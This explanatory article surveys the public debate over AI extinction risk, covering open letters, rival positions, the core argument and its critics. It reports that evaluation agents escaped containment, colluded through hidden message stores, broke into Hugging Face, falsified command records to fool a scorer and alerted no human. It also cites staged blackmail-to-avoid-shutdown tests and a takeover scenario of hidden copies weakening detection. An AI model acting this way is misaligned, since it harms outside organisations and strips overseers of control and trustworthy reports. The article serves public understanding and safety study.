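# Public arguments about extinction risk from AI, and how people receive them

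## What are people being warned about, and who is warning them?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the mental work people do, and in time do it better. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, executives and campaigners have said publicly that such systems could kill everyone. Many of them work at these companies, which people in the field call frontier developers because they build the most capable models. Other specialists think the danger is imaginary or very distant, or that focusing on it takes attention away from the more ordinary harm AI already does. By autumn 2026 the argument had reached cable news, the US Congress and the British Parliament.

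### The vocabulary

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. A virus designed by an AI system would count if it left no survivors, but not if it killed half the world's population.

Existential risk is a wider category that includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world where people survive but machines permanently hold all the power. Speakers and headline writers often switch between the two. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported those words, which describe an existential risk, under a title about extinction, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In a passage included in Axios'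 *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Christiano wrote that after such a loss of control "most people could die", which would fall short of extinction.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Campaigners' definitions differ. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has organised several of the best-known appeals, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, makes being beyond human control part of the definition. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes superintelligence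 as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and "which no human can control".

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an alignment failure in which models being tested on their hacking skill escaped a closed environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Misalignment of this kind may stay hidden until developers give a system more freedom or more ability.

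Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which may speed up progress. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were already writing the large majority of the code going into its codebase, an early step in that direction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the combination of self-improvement and misalignment as a central worry among researchers. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told her it would be "insane" to hand control to a self-improving system that is not clearly aligned.

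P(doom) is a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. There is no agreed definition of the catastrophe or timeframe for it. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, Axios reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Amodei's has no specific outcome or date.

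### Letters, resignations and a book

People had written about these dangers for decades, but mass public appeals began in the spring of 2023, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. Over 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the letter a week later, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Anyone could sign through a form on the website, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The dangers described in the letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", but it does not contain the word "extinction". The proposed pause exempted other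 AI research and products already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). No pause followed, and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported two and a half years later that Silicon Valley had not heeded the call.

Public warnings about AI became explicitly about extinction on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field,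 and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Amodei). The signers asked for no particular law or measure. The center wanted to make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It confirmed signers by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

In addition to the letters, several senior people resigned from AI companies. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. A year later, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led alignment work with him, left the company. Leike wrote on leaving that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI shortly before them. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without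 fear of reprisal. He later led the writing of AI 2027, a story, with dates, of how the following years might unfold.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the present path of AI development will almost certainly cause human extinction. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. AFP reported more than 700 signatures on the first day (*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety soon reported over 50,000 in its newsletter, and the organisers' website has since shown 134,015. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley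 computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Interest nevertheless seemed to have faded by March 2026. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a short introduction to an interview with Soares, describes a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

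That changed on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, when employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,386 on 6 October (Diario TI, *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites*, 2026). A tally from the first evening, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), lists 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Based on LinkedIn's rough headcounts, those are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9%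 of staff. Senior people were better represented than those percentages suggest. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Two of the people who had quit OpenAI in 2024 also signed: Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Sutskever, whose signature Willison (2026) pointed out.

The people who issued warnings in September 2026 did so without a joint statement. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts. He made an accusation more than a request, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger publicly supported him, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and is quoted in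 Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Within days Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development worldwide.

Some later appeals have been narrower. On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

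### Who holds which position

Most participants in the argument hold one of five positions, though several prominent people hold more than one.

Some, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Miotti, want to stop the development of superintelligence. Miotti says that simply slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", but he would let other AI development continue. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going further by permanently banning superintelligence and halting "advanced" AI work until a new federal regulator has written rules. On the day Coxon resigned, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

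Others want to slow AI development, or at least want governments to be able to. The employees behind "Pacing the Frontier" mostly ask for governments to have that ability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Those who sign Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign by YouTube creators, call for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

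Some frontier developers warn about extinction risk while continuing to build AI. Amodei and Altman both signed the 2023 statement about extinction, and both have kept training larger models. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". People in the industry usually explain the continued training by saying that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals.

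A fourth group stresses present and near-term harms. In an interview cited in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford counts misinformation, disruption of work, bias and invasions of privacy among AI's "catastrophic risks to society". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She says concrete technical dangers, such as using unreliable models in nuclear operations, need rigorous assessment. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reported her view in November 2026.

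Some people think the warnings are unfounded. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared them to "an apocalyptic religion". The remark appears in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, where the communication scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses the people giving the warnings of inventing scenarios without evidence. LeCun has since attributed the security incidents of 2026 mainly to engineering failures. The investor Marc Andreessen, unlike the campaigners, wants AI built faster, with no limits.

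These positions do not divide by employer, discipline or party. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in the same field, but LeCun disagrees with the other two. Meta employed LeCun when he made the remark about religion, yet its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier". In November 2026 its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people might lose control of self-improving AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Musk signed the pause letter but has his own frontier developer, xAI, whose staff were conspicuously missing from the July 2026 list.

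Signatories also move between universities and companies. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song both signed the 2023 statement as professors at Berkeley. Three years later they signed the employees' letter, Dragan as head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and Song as a vice-president for AI research at Meta.

The mix of political supporters is even stranger. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Backers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Vice President J.D. Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", a line Miotti quotes with approval.

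## Why do some people say extinction risk should come first?

People who put extinction first disagree about how likely it is, but most of them rely on the same argument. *The Basic Case For Doom*, a blog essay whose writer thinks Yudkowsky's parables and digressions obscure the point, gets through it in a few steps. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. Developers may build AI that far exceeds humans at almost all intellectual tasks.
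2. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend.
3. A capable system with other goals has reason to resist correction.
4. Such a system would have the means to prevail over people.
5. People may not get a second try.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the strongest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a page on the book's website, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, chapter 3 argues that AI will have its own drives, chapters 4 and 5 that it will probably pursue ends nobody intended, and chapter 6 that a superintelligence would have the means to kill everyone. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), regards extinction as the default outcome if governments do not halt development. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%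 without an aggressive policy response.

Paul Christiano makes a more moderate argument. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he describes many of the same dangers but thinks developers and governments could still reduce them a good deal. He now sits on the committee that oversees safety practices across OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Much of the gap between the two versions comes from multiplying the probabilities of the premises. To reach 90% this way, a person has to think each premise is about 98% likely, given the ones before it. Someone who thinks each is 70% likely ends up at 17%.

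### The reasoning behind each premise

Nobody has found a law of nature that stops machines from becoming more intelligent than people. In a short post, *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) concludes that superintelligence is only a matter of time. Christiano worries more about the speed of recursive self-improvement, since each better system would find the next improvement sooner. He thinks six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. He calls the evidence very uncertain, because a shortage of computing power or ever harder problems could slow the process. People who expect AI to spread gradually usually disagree with the argument about speed.

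The second premise is about how developers make these systems. They adjust billions of numerical settings in a language model until its output scores well, rather than writing a goal into it. In reinforcement learning, they strengthen whatever behaviour earned a reward. They can tell from a high score that the behaviour worked in training, but not what the system will aim for elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known small example, a program that learned to circle a boat-racing course, repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection, which favoured only passing on genes but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no food value.

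Better instructions alone would not fix this. *Why ASI alignment is hard*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can't specify exactly what they want from a superintelligence, build exactly what they specify, or tell exactly what they have built. There is some evidence on the other side. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, a sympathetic but unconvinced account, the software blogger Goedecke points out that modern language models are much more human-like than the alien minds in older apocalypse stories.

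An AI system could resist correction because being corrected would interfere with its goal, even if it had no hatred or instinct for survival. Suppose its goal is to get the highest possible test scores. If its developers switch it off or retrain it to pursue a different goal, it will get fewer high scores, so preventing them from doing so serves its goal. The same is true of almost any other goal, and computing power, money and freedom from supervision are useful for almost all of them. This argument applies only to systems that pursue goals over a long period, because a program that answers one question and stops has little to protect. TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster, has reported that models in controlled simulations tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. But researchers staged those situations, so they are better evidence of what a model can do under pressure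 than of what it will do in ordinary use.

Goedecke considers an engineered pathogen the most plausible way for an AI to kill everyone. The AI could make one in an automated laboratory or trick scientists into making it. He ranks nuclear war next, started through military systems that rely on AI, followed by an AI taking control of robots once the economy is full of them. He answers the objection that someone would turn the machine off by arguing that a system able to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data centre.

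This premise has the least direct evidence. Its defenders often use a chess analogy in which a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. That is true of chess, where both sides start with equal pieces and the rules are fixed. But in the real world, people start with the factories, the weapons and the power supply, and nobody knows how far intelligence alone makes up for that. A system that could kill most people also might not be able to kill everyone. Goedecke thinks it would find a way to kill the rest, but he gives no method.

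The last premise is why believers do not want to learn by trial and error. Aircraft designers can learn from crashes because people are still around to study the wreckage. If a superintelligent system took control, nobody could correct the mistake. Tests on weaker systems help only up to a point, since a system that behaves well when it has no chance of taking control may behave differently when it has one.

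The two camps are closer on this point than their probabilities suggest. Christiano also expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, but he is less sure that they will build it that way. MIRI sees little hope in present methods, and its researcher Aaron Scher told TVW that a superintelligence built with them "would go catastrophically wrong".

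### The Hugging Face breach as evidence

Until 2026, the case for worrying about extinction risk was mostly theory, supported by toy examples and staged tests. Today, people who warn about the risk usually start with the Hugging Face breach.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent (a copy of a model that works on its own with software tools) has to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart and off the internet. Many of the exercises were probably impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed.

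Some of the stuck agents found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and posted them. The next day agents used previously unknown security flaws to run commands on the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack.

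The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check how they got it, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents' written reasoning contains many signs that they knew the limits. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, but such objections rarely changed what the group did. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent falsified records by appearing to run one command while actually running another. These were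 small tests, and when the agents gave a reason for tampering with records, it was to deceive the automated scorer.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged agents using an earlier message board, but on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when another alert led to the investigation that uncovered them.

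OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. These cases are weaker evidence of bad goals because all three models mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. But they show that a developer can go three months without knowing where its models are.

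The incidents support some of the five premises much better than others. They are strong evidence that training can produce goals nobody intended. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. The evidence about resisting correction is mixed. The agents falsified records and bypassed controls, but they were trying to pass a test rather than to stay switched on. They were skilled at breaking into computers, one of the abilities a hostile system would need, but they did not try to hurt anyone.

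The conditions were also unusually favourable to misbehaviour, with reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and budgets that let some agents run for days. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded the most important question for extinction risk, which is whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

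Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion writing on her own in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She compares the breach with the simple cheating researchers knew of six months earlier and says it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI. Once governments and armies depended on AI too, the agents could seize power by force.

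Her percentage is an impression, and each later stage of the story assumes that people keep failing to notice. A reader who replied to her listed other routes to a takeover, from nanotechnology to a robot coup, and doubted that most would be available within six months. The breach is also some evidence against the idea that there is no second try, because OpenAI discovered it, locked away the model and tightened its controls. Cotra's answer is that these agents were hardly trying to hide from people, but later ones might, and then there may be no warning this clear.

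### From possible to urgent

People who put extinction risk from AI first think it could happen sooner than an asteroid strike and that people have prepared less for it. An asteroid could also kill everyone, but few people consider that danger urgent enough for governments to drop other business to deal with it.

People who put extinction risk first start with how severe and irreversible extinction would be. Survivors of most disasters can rebuild and change the rules, but extinction would leave no one to do so and would prevent every later generation from existing. Governments usually wait for the first accidents before they regulate a technology, and that approach fails if the first serious accident kills everyone.

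Another argument is that there may be little time to prepare. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, and Christiano, who is less sure, thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Treaties and safety methods tend to take longer than that. Chappell argues from a much weaker claim, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. He thinks this is enough to justify precautions now.

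The claim that few people are working on the problem has weakened the most over time. Campaigners used it for years to argue that one more researcher or one more dollar would make an unusually large difference. A commenter called fergusq told Chappell in January 2026 that the risk was no longer neglected, since the big AI companies, many other organisations and even some governments took it seriously. The employees' letter and the security incidents have drawn in many more since. Campaigners can still argue that the effort is too small for the task. Christiano comes close to this when he writes that the industry is not on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

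### A 1% chance and 8.2 billion people

People who make this case often calculate expected deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all of them, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 82 million, which is more than the number of people who die of all causes in a year. This figure is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies this way and a 1% chance that everybody does.

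The sum is correct, but it measures the size of the whole risk, and a policy deserves credit only for the part it removes. A measure that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives in expectation. To show that extinction risk should come first, someone would also have to compare that benefit with what the same money and political effort could do elsewhere.

Counting expected deaths also doesn't explain why extinction is worse than near-extinction. A 1% chance that AI kills 99% of people gives about 81 million expected deaths, almost as many as a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Philosophers give extinction special weight because future generations would never live, but not everyone agrees that people who never exist have lost anything.

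Chappell's 1% also differs from the one in the sum, because it is the chance that developers build superintelligence soon, not the chance of extinction. He says people can't be confident of surviving that technology. The chance of extinction is his 1% multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. If that second chance is one in ten, the result is 0.1%, or 8.2 million expected deaths.

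A deeper objection is that sums like this can justify anything. In one example, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a billion lives in return. You think the chance that he is telling the truth is tiny, but he can always promise more lives, until the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds the money in it. If a method of making decisions leads you to give him the wallet, something is wrong with the method. Yudkowsky himself named this puzzle Pascal's mugging in 2007.

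The usual reply is that the probabilities people claim for AI are far higher than the stranger's. MIRI's is above 90%, Christiano's is 15% over three years for a risk centred on loss of control, and Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", as Chivers reported. Homeowners insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The conclusion doesn't depend on astronomical harm, either. A 1% chance of 80 million deaths would still mean 800,000 expected deaths, and governments would spend heavily to prevent that. The reply is good when the argument counts only people now alive and uses probabilities of around 1%, but the objection still applies to arguments that multiply a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk by trillions of future lives.

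The reply can't show that 1% is right. In the discussion under Chappell's post, fergusq put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far less than 1%. He argued that today's language models lack abilities it would need, such as judging what they don't know and learning it efficiently. He pointed out that in 1843, an equally exciting period for computing, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of a calculating machine's powers, and that the first general-purpose digital computer came a century later. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of extraordinary progress, when a fair number of experts take it seriously, than in one picked at random.

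Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that no outcome could refute a 2% forecast, since someone who believes 2% and someone who believes 0.002% both expect a decade without superintelligence. That is true of a single forecast about a single event, but such a decade could not confirm the smaller number either. The Hugging Face breach is more useful because it bears directly on one of the premises, and people can argue about what it shows without first agreeing on a probability.

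### A ban, a slowdown or more research

Chappell calls only for "urgent further investigation and precautionary measures" and does not specify what form they should take, so someone could accept all five premises and still not know which policy to support.

The case for more safety research requires the fewest additional assumptions. Its supporters have to believe that work done now will help with systems that don't exist yet. Fergusq rejected this, arguing that nobody can study a technology before it is invented, and Chappell admitted that he didn't know the field well enough to answer. The summer's incidents have weakened the objection, since researchers can now study deception and unauthorised cooperation in real models, and OpenAI is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. It is unclear whether the lessons will apply to a system far cleverer than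 its monitors.

The case for a slowdown also assumes that developers would use the extra time to make AI safer, and that a cautious company or country would not lose the lead to a careless one. Christiano thinks that only domestic and international coordination can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, though he also wants companies to slow down on their own where necessary. OpenAI has accepted a limited version, "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risk, which leaves OpenAI to judge when that is needed. A slowdown would also delay any benefits of the technology, including new medicines, so its supporters have to believe the added safety is worth the wait.

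A ban is a stronger measure still. It makes sense if a delay of a few years would be too short to solve alignment, and if governments could find and stop secret projects anywhere in the world. It also means giving up the benefits of superintelligence for as long as the ban lasts. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate of over 90% for the chance of disaster would easily accept that loss, but someone who thinks the chance is 1% would find it much harder to accept, because on that view the ban would very probably prevent a technology that would have turned out well. The difference in probability therefore matters more for a ban than for research, which both people could support.

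Other believers accept most of the same premises but conclude that they should build superintelligence as fast as they can. Goedecke describes researchers who think that the first developer to succeed will be able to stop all the others, and that an aligned superintelligence is humanity's best chance of surviving in the long run. They reason that if somebody is going to build it anyway, it should be someone careful. They also believe their own team could give the system the right goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think no team can do that with present methods, so they think it makes no difference who builds it first.

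## Why do others think the danger is remote or misdescribed?

People who reject the case for extinction risk reject different parts of it. Some doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, or at least that today's companies can. Others expect AI to become very powerful but think people will keep control of it. Still others accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but see no good reason to think it would kill everyone.

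Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they think AI could eventually automate most mental work. But they expect this to take decades, giving institutions time to adapt, and they think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

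### How fast will AI spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four steps that people often treat as one. Invention is developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or application, is building products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of use through society, which may require new laws or changes in how firms are organised. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of language models (the invention), AI code editors (the product) and individuals using them to write simple apps (early adoption). People feel the benefits and harm of AI only when someone uses it, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in anything else.

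Their main historical example is electricity. Productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central generating station, because electric power saved factories little until owners redesigned them around production lines.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are costly. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly predicted the illness from the treatment.

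Narayanan and Kapoor also see limits on how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar limits in drug testing and economic policy, because both require experiments on people.

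The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It thinks the boldest users set the pace, however cautious hospitals may be, and it cares most about governments, armies and the AI companies themselves. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own models, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop them from automating AI research. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the group concludes that self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more data than a person does, and it sees no reason why that should always be true. This is a good answer about cars but a weaker one about medicine, because a drug takes just as long to work in a patient however clever the researcher is.

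The two sides measure the speed of AI's diffusion differently. The AI Futures Project mostly counts people who use AI at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how much of people's work depends on it. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that almost a year after OpenAI put its first "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

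Evidence from 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the wider economy. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, found average GDP growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Kapoor and Narayanan discussed his article in May in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

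Change has been much faster inside the AI companies. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. Narayanan and Kapoor had written a year earlier that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a judgement that now looks much more doubtful.

They also argue that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence even if it happened. They think a powerful AI system is limited mostly from outside, by the experiments it would have to run and the institutions that would have to accept it, and that a better design can't remove those limits. Nothing that has happened so far tests this. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve self-improvement.

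### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual version of the premise that AI could far exceed humans at almost all intellectual tasks. They say nobody can rank different species on a single scale of intelligence, and that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People have gained power mainly through better tools, which now include AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people using AI.

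The AI Futures Project answers that the same reasoning would prove that no machine can be bigger than a person. Size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a human depending on what you measure, but everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. This answers the complaint about definitions but not the point about tools. A hostile AI would still have to defeat people who have capable AI systems helping them. Whether those systems would keep helping them depends on alignment.

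Part of this dispute can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that both depend so much on chance that skilled people are already close to the limit of what is possible. The AI Futures Project saw no reason to think the limit was there. Better methods have repeatedly improved on the best human forecasting, and each time someone might have mistaken the previous record for the limit.

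Recent evidence weakens the prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Giving to charity is not clearly against a person's interests, so this result does not strictly contradict the prediction. But the prediction rested on the claim that people were already near the limit, which now looks wrong for persuasion. That matters for the extinction argument because persuasion is one way an AI system might prevail over people.

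### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's case on safety rests on their premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, but it doesn't depend on AI spreading slowly. They agree that developers can't guarantee an AI system's goals, but they think people can limit what it can do. An operator can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and give it access only to what it needs for the job. They compare this with the defences against phishing emails. Spam filters and browser warnings provide most of the protection, and nobody tries to build a word processor that refuses to write such emails. They also expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so that people would discover dangerous faults while the stakes were low.

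Narayanan and Kapoor deny two premises of the extinction argument, that a misaligned system would have the means to prevail and that people may not get a second try. In their guide, they go so far as to write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

The AI Futures Project accepts that such controls help while AI is close to human level, but doubts they would hold afterwards. It compares a superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A good password stops an ordinary criminal, but a target of Mossad needs a different kind of protection. Intelligence agencies also put great effort into making sure their own people aren't working for the enemy, which is roughly what alignment means for AI.

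The Hugging Face breach bears on this dispute more than on any other between the two sides. OpenAI's agents were nowhere near superintelligent, and the company had tried to isolate them and was monitoring them, but they still got out and attacked another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards and let the evaluation continue after an alert, so it had not really tried the methods they recommend. But their argument depends on companies applying those methods in practice while racing each other.

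The AI Futures Project had made this point a year earlier about Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. An update went live without proper testing, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and after a brief shutdown millions of people went back to asking it factual questions. So recent events have weakened the claim that control is easy, but they don't show whether careful operators could control a much more capable system.

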